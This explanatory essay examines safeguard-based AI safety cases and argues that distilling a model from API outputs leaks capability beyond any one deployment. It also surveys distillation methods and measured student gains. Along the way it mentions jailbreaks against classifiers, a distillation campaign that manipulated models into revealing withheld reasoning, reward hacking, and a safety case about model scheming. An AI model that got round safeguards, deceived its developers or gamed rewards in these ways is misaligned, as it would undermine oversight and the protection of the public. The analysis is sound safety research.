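# Distillation of API outputs and the limits of deployment-specific AI safety arguments

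## Closed weights, controlled access and the argument for safety

A large language model is a program that continues text. It works on tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software around it picks one, appends it and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers, billions of them in a large model, that training gradually adjusts until the predictions fit the data. Training a leading model takes a great deal of data, hardware and skilled work, but the result is a set of files, and anyone with those files and enough computing power can run the model.

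Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can then download the resulting open-weight model, run it privately and train it further, and the developer cannot recall it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, concedes in its statement on open-weight models that they widen access, strengthen competition in some uses and give customers more control. The company disputes that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and cites biology as an area where the reverse may be true.

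Other developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, keep the weights of their main models on servers they control and sell access through an API (application programming interface). The customer's software sends a request to these servers, which run the model and send back only the answer. A request and its response make up an exchange. Many current models also write a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text that works through the task, before the final answer. The developer decides whether the customer can read it.

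Every request passes through the developer's servers, where the developer can apply safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a plausible set for an imaginary company. The company trains its assistant to refuse requests that could contribute to large-scale harm. A classifier, a separate model that sorts text into harmful and harmless, screens each request, and a second classifier reads the request together with the answer and can block the answer. Identity checks make it hard to open a new account after a ban, and staff report the worst users to the authorities. The company also pays for reports of jailbreaks (prompts that get round the safeguards), buys jailbreaks on black markets once they become cheap enough for an amateur, and updates the assistant and the classifiers against them every 24 hours. Only the refusal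 training is part of the assistant's own weights, and further training can undo it. The other safeguards depend on software, staff and records outside the model, so they would not apply to a copy that someone ran elsewhere.

### Inability and safeguards

A company or a regulator can ask for a safety case to decide whether such an arrangement is safe enough to launch. The format comes from older industries, including six in Britain according to *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024). Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the British Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment".

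Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot will not help an amateur make a nerve agent, and its evidence is that forty hired testers failed to get usable instructions out of it in a month. To connect this evidence to the claim, the developer needs an argument that the testers are at least as good as real attackers and that the chatbot they tested behaves like the one on sale. A sceptical reader will usually question this argument, since the test results themselves may be sound.

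Clymer and colleagues' 2024 framework sorts safety arguments by what prevents the harm, and illustrates them with a robber who might steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant, who could not take the diamond even if it were unguarded. In a control argument, the robber is in jail. Two further kinds, meant for stronger systems, rest on the robber's honesty and on the word of a trusted security firm. When the concern is misuse by people, the safeguards just described are the jail, and the control argument becomes a safeguards argument.

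An inability argument has to hold for a model stripped of every restriction. A red team, a group assigned to attack the system, works out what people could do with the model if its weights were public. It then designs harmless proxy tasks that a model would have to manage before it could help with the real tasks, and the developer fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on demonstrations of those proxies. If the model still fails by a comfortable margin, the developer has evidence of inability. A control argument first requires the weights to be secure. The developer then only has to show that the red team fails against the model with its controls in place.

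An inability argument supports a weights-level claim, meaning a claim about what the model can do no matter who runs it. A safeguards argument is deployment-specific because it depends on the controls around the model, so it no longer holds when someone else runs a copy of the weights on their own machine.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability, and that this would stop working once systems crossed dangerous capability thresholds. Since 2025, developers have acted as if that point were near or past. Anthropic first deployed models behind classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons in May 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Actual safety arguments have also come to resemble textbook safety cases. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* sets out its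 reasoning on misaligned models as eight numbered claims, two of which concern whether the company's measures would mitigate catastrophic harm if a model were misaligned.

### A safeguards argument, claim by claim

In a 2025 example by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, tests have shown that an assistant without safeguards would give meaningful help to someone attempting large-scale harm. The developer can therefore no longer argue that the assistant is incapable of giving such help, and instead wants to show that the safeguards keep the added risk, measured as expected harm, below a threshold T. The example doesn't specify the type of harm, though much of its detail points to pathogens.

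| Claim | What it asserts | Support offered |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The assistant does not raise risk in a class X above T | C1, C2 and C3 together |
| C1 | It could raise the risk that far only by helping novices attempt misuse through one pathway, Y | Experts' assessment of dangerous-capability tests |
| C2 | With safeguards in place and procedures followed, risk through Y stays below T | C2.1 to C2.3 |
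| C2.1 | The developer corrects a deployment within a month of spotting excessive risk | Written procedures |
| C2.2 | Safeguard tests give a conservative bound on risk for the month ahead | Red-team results, simulation, expert judgement |
| C2.3 | That bound is currently below T | The resulting risk estimate |
| C3 | Safeguards stay in place, or improve, for the whole deployment | Commitments by the developer; no outsider seems both motivated and able to remove them |

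Most of the work goes into C2.2. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask. Red-team members then try to get the assistant to fulfil them. The developer pays these testers for success, and they hold no shares in the company. The developer grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards. The results give a curve for each tester, showing how many requests were fulfilled for the hours spent on evasion. Account bans would make the results erratic, so testers take a time penalty instead. A second team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks.

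The attacker in this exercise is a "novice actor", someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts once the novice has spent more than two weeks on it.

The developer then converts lost time into risk. For any situation, risk is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt,$$

where $a$ is the expected number of attempts, $D$ the expected damage from a successful one, $f_T(t)$ the distribution of the time that attackers invest, and $p(t)$ the chance of success after time $t$. The assistant's contribution, which Clymer and colleagues call uplift, is a difference:

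$$U = R_{\text{post}} - R_{\text{none}}.$$

$R_{\text{post}}$ uses the success curve for attackers who have the assistant with its safeguards, and $R_{\text{none}}$ uses the curve for attackers in a world without the assistant. Harm that would have happened anyway therefore does not count against the assistant. (The printed formula for $R_{\text{none}}$ contains the curve for the assistant without safeguards, evidently by mistake, since the definitions include a separate curve for a world without it.)

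To get the safeguarded curve, the developer stretches the unsafeguarded one. If a novice can put $Q$ requests a day to an unrestricted assistant, $r$ requests take $r/Q$ days. Behind safeguards they take longer by $E(r)$, the evasion time from the red-team test, and the chance of success at the end is the same:

$$p_{\text{post}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

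In this model, safeguards only delay the attacker. A novice who makes sixty requests at two a day would finish on day 30. If evading the safeguards for all sixty adds ninety days, the novice doesn't reach the same chance of success until day 120, and many novices will have given up by then.

Clymer and colleagues checked the one-month period in C2.1 by simulating the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, one that works on any question. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, so a developer who reacts within a month has time to repair the safeguards or, at worst, restrict access to the assistant. They call the month arbitrary and the uplift calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". The calculation is useful mainly because it requires the developer to write down who the attacker is and what counts as harm.

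### The system boundary

Every claim in the table is about "the assistant", so someone has to decide what that term covers. In the 2024 framework, it covers a macrosystem, which is the models plus the other software and the people needed to run them safely. For OpenAI, that would include millions of running instances of GPT-4, the contractors who review flagged outputs, and the procedures for changing the deployment. Users, online services and physical infrastructure are outside the macrosystem and make up the deployment setting. The argument also holds only for a set period, its window, after which a regulator would want a reassessment. Together, these choices define the system boundary.

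The same weights can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), assessing an AI system's safety requires considering the surrounding system and its context. This is harder for a company that builds on another firm's model, because the supplier may update the model after the company has finished its assessment.

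Developers do not always specify clearly which system and which deployment a safety case covers. Google DeepMind published a safety case to show that a model was incapable of scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that the safety case did not describe the system it covered. "AI model" could mean the language model alone, or could include its memory, tools and guardrails. The safety case applied to "internal deployment" but did not fully explain which teams would use the model, or for what.

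Some people may also have access to a model without the safeguards its safety case assumes. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms. Roughly 50,000 people had that access and produced around 133 million exchanges, as The Next Web reported from the company's own risk report. A safety case about customers whose traffic is screened by classifiers could have been entirely correct without covering these people.

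In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examine a fictional robotics firm that lets an AI agent write code for its products. One of their challenges to the firm's claim that it can take the agent down in time is that the agent's code may already be in shipped products, where it would remain after the agent was switched off. They add that such firms would benefit from a safety case for the general-purpose model itself, which they could include in their own safety cases, but that frontier developers do not currently make these available.

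### Answers that train other models

Answers from an API can outlast a deployment in the same way, because people can train models on them. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains that developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. An outsider with API access can use it too.

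Stealing a model's weights differs from distilling its outputs. A thief must first defeat the developer's computer security, but then has the teacher model itself, with all its abilities. A distiller trains a separate model, with its own weights, that may be much less capable than the teacher. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) describes operators who manipulated the company's models into reproducing reasoning that OpenAI withholds from its customers. The operators did this without breaking encryption or compromising a database.

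Anthropic's safety policy provides for additional security and deployment safeguards, but neither kind is well suited to preventing distillation. Securing the weights does not stop someone from training another model on the outputs. Misuse classifiers are designed to detect harmful requests, and a distiller may send ordinary ones, such as requests for help with data analysis.

The 2025 example does not count harm done with a distilled model. If a rival company collects many of the assistant's answers, trains a student that does not refuse harmful requests, and publishes the weights, a novice can download the student and plan an attack with it. The novice never sends the assistant a request, and its safeguards never delay the novice, so $E(r)$ is zero and $R_{\text{post}}$ does not include the expected damage. The rival is not a novice, has far more than $30,000, and may never have sent a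 request on the experts' list of harmful requests. C3 still holds because nobody has removed a safeguard from the assistant.

C1 is the claim that fails. As worded, it says the assistant can raise the risk above the threshold only by helping novices through pathway Y, but a harmful student model would be another way. The evidence for C1 is an expert assessment of what the assistant can do, which doesn't show who will train on its answers. Clymer and colleagues offer their case as one possible path, limited to safeguards on an API, so the omission is understandable. But a developer who copied the structure for a real product would have to either argue that student models add little to the risk or explicitly narrow C0 to harm done by the assistant's own users.

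The subtraction in the uplift formula can hide the problem further. $R_{\text{none}}$ is the existing level of risk without the assistant. If the developer re-estimates it after capable students have spread, the baseline rises and the assistant's measured contribution shrinks, partly because of capability that came from the assistant itself. To avoid this, the developer would have to estimate $R_{\text{none}}$ for a world in which it had never launched the assistant, which is harder than estimating it for one in which it switches the assistant off today. Switching the assistant off is also the last resort in C2.1, and it has no effect on a student already in circulation.

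Under the broader wording of the 2024 framework, a macrosystem causes a catastrophe if the event would have been unlikely without the direct involvement of AI systems that "are part of or originate from" it. Stolen weights plainly originate from the deployed system. A student model's weights do not, but some of its training data do, and the definition alone does not settle which of these matters. This difficulty affects an inability argument less, because a teacher model that cannot cause the harm has little to teach about it. A student that also learns from other sources could still become more capable than its teacher.

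Developers treat distillation as dangerous when they write about threats. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) lists it as one of seven areas of harm, alongside cyber operations and biological misuse. A month later, Anthropic warned in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that companies had released distilled models with near-frontier capabilities but without safeguards to match. Anthropic competes with those companies and has a commercial reason to object, but the concern does not depend on its motives.

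Leakage is the spread of capability from a deployed model to models outside the deployment through its outputs, without theft of weights. A safety argument based on the controls around one deployment may need to include a claim about leakage. Whether it does, and what the claim must contain, depends largely on evidence about what student models gain from training on a teacher model's outputs. If they gain little, or nothing dangerous, a developer can omit leakage without weakening the argument much. If they gain a lot, people can still disagree about how responsible the developer is for a model that someone else trained and released.

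## How a model learns from another model's outputs, and how much it gains

How a student model learns depends on what the teacher model's interface reveals. Sometimes the student's developer can see the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token. Sometimes the teacher returns only a grade for something the student wrote. An ordinary API customer gets the text of the teacher's answers and perhaps part of the reasoning behind them.

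### Training on probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Like Rich Caruana and collaborators before them, they wanted to shrink their own models. A company could afford to train a very large network, or ten networks whose predictions it averaged, but running them for many users was slow and expensive. So Hinton and his coauthors trained a small network to reproduce the large one's predictions.

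Ordinary training uses only the correct answer. Hinton and colleagues pointed out that a good network's probabilities for the wrong answers are informative too. A network that labels pictures may give a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that is still many times higher than its probability of being a carrot. A student model that matches these ratios learns which things resemble each other.

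The network first computes a score for each option, called a logit. The softmax function turns the teacher's logits $v_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(v_i/T)}{\sum_j\exp(v_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together, so that the small ones become large enough to affect training. The student computes its own probabilities $q_i$ from its own logits $z_i$ at the same temperature, and training lowers the loss

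$$L=(1-\lambda)\,T^2\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log q_i\Big)+\lambda\Big(-\log q_c^{(T=1)}\Big),$$

where $c$ is the correct answer. The first bracket is the cross-entropy between teacher and student, which is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. The second is the ordinary training loss. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results when $\lambda$, the weight on the ordinary loss, was small. They included the factor $T^2$ because a higher temperature shrinks the first term's effect on the weights by roughly that factor. At very high temperatures the gradient for each logit is close to $(z_i-v_i)/(NT^2)$, with $N$ the number of options, so the student is in effect copying the teacher's logits.

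Suppose a language had only three tokens, and both models had to complete "The capital of Australia is".

| | Canberra | Sydney | cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's logit | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Teacher's probability, T = 1 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Teacher's probability, T = 2 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Student's logit | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Student's probability, T = 1 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 |
| Student's probability, T = 2 | 0.506 | 0.186 | 0.307 |

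The student already prefers Canberra, but it ranks cheese above Sydney. At $T=2$ the cross-entropy is

$$-(0.665\ln 0.506+0.245\ln 0.186+0.090\ln 0.307)\approx 0.970.$$

A perfect copy of the teacher would have a loss of 0.832, so the student can reduce its loss of 0.970 by at most 0.138. The ordinary loss is $-\ln 0.665\approx 0.408$. With $\lambda=0.1$, the total loss is $0.9\times4\times0.970+0.1\times0.408\approx3.53$.

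Each training step changes a logit in proportion to the difference between the student's probability and its target. If the targets are the teacher's probabilities, the step raises the logits for Canberra and Sydney and lowers the logit for cheese. Training on the correct answer alone raises only Canberra's logit and lowers the other two, so it doesn't teach the student that Sydney is a more sensible mistake than cheese, as the teacher's probabilities do.

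In one of Hinton and colleagues' experiments, a large network made 67 errors on a test of handwritten digits and a smaller one made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match the probabilities the large one produced at a temperature of 20, it made 74 errors.

A language model can learn in this way at every position in a text. To do this, the student's developer needs the teacher's probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which is tens of thousands of numbers per token. In the simplest version, the two models must also divide text into the same tokens. Commercial APIs seldom provide the full set of probabilities. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) describes these APIs as black boxes that hide the next-token probabilities, the architecture and the training data. So this method is mainly available to developers who distill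 their own models and to anyone who distills an open-weight model.

### Training on text

An outsider can still train on the words. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, worked out how for machine translation. Ideally, the student would match the teacher's probabilities for complete answers $y$ to a request $x$:

$$L=-\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log q(y\mid x)$$

Nobody can compute this sum, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. Kim and Rush replaced it with a single answer $\hat y$, the best one that a search through the teacher's outputs could find:

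$$L\approx-\log q(\hat y\mid x)=-\sum_j\log q(\hat y_j\mid x,\hat y_{<j})$$

The student model is trained with the ordinary next-token loss, using the teacher's answers in place of human-written ones. Anyone who can fine-tune a model on documents can therefore distill one with the same software.

The approximation worked even though, in one language pair, the single best translation held only about 1.3% of the teacher's total probability. From English to German, students trained on the teacher's text did better than students trained on its word-by-word probabilities, and from Thai to English the two did about equally well. Kim and Rush's best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality.

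Text carries less information per request than the probabilities themselves. If an outsider asked the teacher in the table the Australian question a thousand times at a temperature of 1, it would answer Canberra about 867 times, Sydney 117 times and cheese 16 times. This recovers the probabilities but takes a thousand requests. An outsider who asked once would probably see only "Canberra".

Most of what people now call distillation is this second method. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests "synthetic data" as a better name, since the student learns to predict text that a stronger model wrote.

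The method needs requests that cover what the student should learn. The two models can have different vocabularies and architectures. One weakness is that the student also learns the teacher's errors. Another is that the student trains on text the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue from its own text. If it makes a mistake early in an answer, it may have to continue from text unlike any the teacher wrote, which can lead to more mistakes.

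### Training on agent sessions

An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps by using tools. Asked to repair a program, it might search the files, run the tests, change a line and run the tests again. A recorded session contains the task $x$, the agent's actions $a_1,a_2,\dots$ (with any visible reasoning) and the results $o_1,o_2,\dots$ that the tools returned. The student learns to predict the actions:

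$$L=-\sum_k\log q(a_k\mid x,a_1,o_1,\dots,a_{k-1},o_{k-1})$$

The results appear in the history but are excluded from the loss, because they came from the computer, which the student doesn't need to imitate. (Gudibande and colleagues similarly trained on conversations and computed the loss only on the chatbot's side.) Sessions also have an advantage over written answers, because the developer can often check sessions automatically and discard those in which the program still fails its tests.

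Errors accumulate more in a multi-step task than in a short answer. If the student opens the wrong file at step three, every later step starts from a situation that isn't in the teacher's recording. The recorded actions are also of little use if the student has different tools from the teacher's, or none.

A developer can partly overcome this by rebuilding the software environment where the recorded work took place. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi saved coding sessions between its own models and their users, then replayed them through Claude to produce training data. Xiaomi also used Claude to reconstruct the users' software environments from the transcripts. In a working environment, a student model can attempt the task instead of only training on the teacher's outputs.

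### The teacher as grader

Letting a model attempt tasks and rewarding the good attempts is called reinforcement learning. In the version that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1, described in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model writes a group of answers to each question (16 in DeepSeek's case) and each answer gets a reward $r_i$. The training software then computes how far each answer stands above or below the group:

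$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more probable and those with a negative $A_i$ less probable. If four answers score 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, their $A_i$ values are about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

For mathematics and programming, a simple rule can supply the reward by comparing the result with a known solution or by running tests. No such rule exists for essays or advice, but a stronger model can grade them. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude as a source of rewards by sending it grading tasks with a rubric. Distillers also use a teacher model to write tens of thousands of training tasks.

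Calling the teacher for every attempt is expensive, so a developer may collect its judgements once and train a separate reward model on them. DeepSeek did this with its own earlier model, V3, which compared pairs of answers to the same question four times per pair, with the answers in random order. DeepSeek averaged the four scores, kept only the pairs with a clear difference, and trained a reward model for helpfulness on the remaining 66,000 pairs. A developer could use the same procedure with another company's model as the judge.

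A student that learns from grades trains on its own attempts, so the training covers its typical mistakes. It can also find solutions that the teacher would not have written, if the teacher can recognise them as good. But the student must already succeed some of the time. If all 16 answers are equally bad, every $r_i$ equals the mean and there is nothing to learn from. The student may also find answers that score well without being good, which is called reward hacking. DeepSeek found that longer training on a reward model's preferences could cause reward hacking, and used those rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final training stage.

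A grade can be a single number, so estimating leakage by counting the tokens a developer sold would underestimate how much occurs through grading.

### Measuring the gain

To compare results from different experiments, it helps to express the student's gain as a share of the gap recovered:

$$g=\frac{\text{student after}-\text{student before}}{\text{teacher}-\text{student before}}$$

All three scores must come from the same test. If $g$ is 0, the student gained nothing. A value of 1 means it matched its teacher, and a negative value means the training lowered its score.

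Hinton and colleagues' second experiment, on speech recognition, gives an example. Their existing network classified 58.9% of short slices of sound correctly, and the average of ten such networks classified 61.1%. A single network that trained on the averaged predictions reached 60.8%, so

$$g=\frac{60.8-58.9}{61.1-58.9}=\frac{1.9}{2.2}\approx0.86.$$

Because $g$ is a relative measure, it can mislead about how dangerous a student model is. A strong base model that recovers half of a small gap may end up far more capable than a weak one that recovers nine tenths of a large gap. The measure also includes any gains the student could have made without the teacher.

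### Imitation in 2023

In early 2023, Stanford researchers released Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA model fine-tuned on answers from an OpenAI model. Similar projects followed within weeks, including Vicuna, whose developers put its quality at 90% of ChatGPT's. Many people in the industry concluded that closed models would soon lose their advantage.

Gudibande and colleagues tested this by building their own imitations. They collected ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, including about 50,000 from the website ShareGPT, and fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on them. The results surprised them at first, because crowd workers who compared answers without knowing their source rated about 70% of the imitations' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

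On tests with definite right answers, however, the imitations did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. These tests included exam questions, factual questions and short programming tasks. Training on more data of the same kind didn't help. The imitations had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, while the most heavily trained imitation did so 81% of the time. Between the same two models, the share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, an imitation's comparison of two algorithms had the same layout as ChatGPT's, but its content was completely wrong.

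Gudibande and colleagues got better results with a second dataset, 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of a test called Natural Questions. ChatGPT scored 31 on the test, and the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before any imitation training. Training on the broad conversations lowered the model's score to 15, a $g$ of −0.45, while training only on the targeted questions raised it to 27, a $g$ of 0.64. The 7-billion-parameter model closed 0.36 of its gap with ChatGPT after training on the same questions.

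So even in 2023 a student could close much of the gap on a narrow task. The false promise, according to Gudibande and colleagues, was that a student could catch up on every task by training on a modest number of assorted answers. They attributed the failure to the base models, which had learned far less in their original training than ChatGPT had, and advised open-source developers to improve those instead. They also reached a conclusion that later mattered more, which was that if two groups have equally good base models, one can easily copy the behaviour of the other's model.

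### Why reasoning traces changed the results

The final answer to a competition problem may be one number, such as 809. A student model that trains on only the question and that number learns almost nothing about how to solve the next problem. A reasoning trace contains all the steps that led to the answer, including working through small cases, guessing a pattern, checking it and often making a mistake and correcting it. Each step is much easier to predict from the steps before it than the final number is from the question.

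In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which it had trained largely by reinforcement learning, along with six smaller models distilled from it. To make the smaller models, DeepSeek fine-tuned open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen series and Meta's Llama series on about 800,000 samples generated with R1, and did no reinforcement learning on these models. For comparison, it also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science, without any data from R1.

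| Test | Related Qwen model before | Reinforcement learning only | Distilled from R1 | R1 itself | Approximate g for distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (school competition mathematics) | 26.7 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 | 0.86 |
| MATH-500 (easier mathematics) | 84.0 | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 | 0.77 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0 | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 | 0.58 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | – | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 | – |

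DeepSeek gave no scores for the student before training, so the first column uses scores from *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model from the same family that Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions. The values of $g$ are therefore estimates, but the student clearly recovered most of the gap in mathematics and less of it in science. One likely reason is that the science questions depend more on factual knowledge, which traces about other problems don't supply.

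Distillation also beat reinforcement learning on all four tests. On the programming problems, it closed about two thirds of the gap between the model trained only with reinforcement learning and R1. Distillation added roughly 46 points on AIME, but the student could have gained about 20 of those through reinforcement learning, without any teacher. The difference between the two methods, here about 26 points, is therefore a better measure of how much the developer's outputs contributed. Better methods of reinforcement learning would make that difference smaller, and DeepSeek tried only its own.

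Alibaba's base model may also have seen reasoning traces from other models during its original training, since such text was already on the web. DeepSeek worried that this had affected its reinforcement learning results, so it repeated the experiment on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from August 2024, before OpenAI released the first reasoning model. After reinforcement learning, that model scored 22.3 on AIME, compared with 7.9 for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. The distilled model of the same size, built on a different Qwen release, scored 55.5.

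A student can also learn from very little data, as Muennighoff and colleagues showed in the same month. They collected 59,029 questions, most of them mathematical, and asked Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model for a reasoning trace and a solution to each. They discarded badly formatted examples and every question that either of two Qwen models could solve. From the rest they chose a varied set of 1,000 examples, favoring long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs.

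AIME 2024 has 30 problems. The model solved 8 of them before the training and 15 after it, and Gemini solved 18. That makes $g$ 0.70, but each problem is a tenth of the gap, so the second decimal is not meaningful. Muennighoff and colleagues also report 17 problems, for a $g$ of 0.90, but only with budget forcing, in which the software adds the word "Wait" whenever the model would stop thinking, to make it continue. Budget forcing is applied when the model is used and does not change its weights. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) later found that the link between thinking length and accuracy came mainly from cutting the model's thinking short, and that it appeared whether or not a model had been through distillation. The lower figure, 0.70, is therefore the better measure of what the model learned from Gemini's outputs.

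The model's score depended heavily on which examples it was trained on. The best 1,000 examples gave a score of 50.0, 1,000 random examples gave 36.7, and 1,000 chosen only for variety gave 26.7, the same as before training. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3, close to the score from the best 1,000, but took more than fifty times as much computation. The intervals around these scores are wide, and the interval for the difference runs from the full set being 13 points worse than the best 1,000 to its being 20 points better.

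The team asked Gemini for all 59,029 answers and used the length of the traces to choose the thousand it kept. An API provider would therefore have seen 59,029 exchanges, so the result does not show that a thousand are enough to copy a model's reasoning. Someone who now knows which examples work could ask for fewer answers.

Muennighoff and colleagues used a model to grade the 1,000 solutions, and it marked only 53.6% as correct. They had kept the wrong ones on purpose because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning. They think the gain was large because Qwen's original training already included a great deal of reasoning, and the fine-tuning only activated an existing ability. If they are right, the difference from 2023 is smaller than it seems, because the student again copied a style. This time the style included working step by step, checking and starting over, which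 makes answers more accurate. Qwen2.5 was also a much better base model than the LLaMA of 2023.

This explanation supports a safety argument in one way and weakens it in another. Strictly speaking, a capability that was already in the base model did not leak from the teacher. But if people could not use that capability until they had the teacher's traces, the traces still gave them access to it.

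### Coding and agent work in 2026

DeepSeek's programming test consists of self-contained problems, whereas distillers in 2026 mostly want models that can do long tasks with tools. The most direct evidence on these abilities comes from the companies that sell the teacher models. Anthropic writes in its September report that, in its own research, distillation gave "significant uplift" in agent work, coding, data analysis and logical reasoning, with fewer exchanges than the campaigns it had caught were collecting. Those campaigns ranged from about 400,000 exchanges to more than 151 million, so "fewer" could still be a lot, and Anthropic gives no scores. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that in OpenAI's experiments, student models did better at coding and defensive security after training on exact reasoning traces than after training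 on summaries.

Both companies have an interest in concluding that distillation is effective. Their findings agree with the public results on mathematics and programming, and a student can probably learn agent work from examples too. But outsiders lack the teacher's score and the student's scores before and after distillation, so they cannot compute $g$ for an agent task. It could be well below the 0.86 on competition mathematics, because errors accumulate over a long session, or higher, because agents can check their work as they go.

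### A formula for the student's loss

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, looked for a general rule. They trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens of web text, and fitted a formula for the student's loss $L_S$. The loss here is the cross-entropy on text the model hasn't seen, and lower is better:

$$L_S=L_T+\frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde L_S\,d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

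$L_T$ is the teacher's loss, $N_S$ is the student's number of parameters, and $D_S$ is the number of tokens the student trains on. $\tilde L_S$ is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The other letters are positive constants that Busbridge and colleagues estimated from their runs, and the predictions were within about 1% of the measured losses.

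The formula starts from the teacher's loss and adds a penalty for imperfect copying. The penalty shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens, and it disappears for an infinitely large student with infinite data. The teacher's size and training data have no separate place in the formula, since they matter only through how good the teacher became. (With every constant positive, the formula never puts a student ahead of its teacher, although this did happen in some of the runs.)

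A better teacher has a lower $L_T$, but the copying penalty grows as $L_T$ falls, and past a certain point that growth outweighs the lower $L_T$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a teacher with a loss of 2.40 leaves its student with a penalty of 0.30, and a better teacher with a loss of 2.20 leaves its student with 0.55. The students end at 2.70 and 2.75, so the better teacher produces the worse student, an effect called the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues measured this gap directly and found that students' predictions differed increasingly from a teacher's as the teacher improved. They attribute it to how well each model can learn, which depends only partly on size.

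They also compared distillation with ordinary training. Given enough data and computing power, ordinary training always does as well as distillation. If a developer has to train the teacher first and wants only one student, it should train the student directly. Distillation works better when the teacher already exists, up to an amount of computing that grows with the size of the student. A company that distills a competitor's model uses a teacher that somebody else has already paid to train, so its only cost is the price of the answers.

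Nobody can use the fitted formula to calculate leakage through an API, though. The students in these experiments were trained on the teacher's full probabilities during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, while an API customer usually fine-tunes a finished model on text. Loss on web pages also doesn't measure ability in programming or chemistry. The capacity gap is still evidence against assuming that leakage must grow with every improvement in the teacher. It is unclear how strongly the gap applies to reasoning traces, since even R1's smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9 on AIME after training on outputs from a teacher with 671 billion parameters.

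### What limits the student

The base model sets the first limit on how much a student gains. When Gudibande and colleagues enlarged the base model, scores rose steadily, but adding imitation data left them flat. DeepSeek's Qwen students also improved with size, scoring 28.9, 55.5, 69.7 and 72.6 on AIME at 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Size isn't the only factor, since the student built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 70.0, slightly below the largest Qwen student. On the science questions, the Llama student did better, with 65.2 to Qwen's 62.1. Developers that already have a strong model are therefore best placed to benefit from a leading model's outputs, and those with a weak one may gain little even from millions of exchanges.

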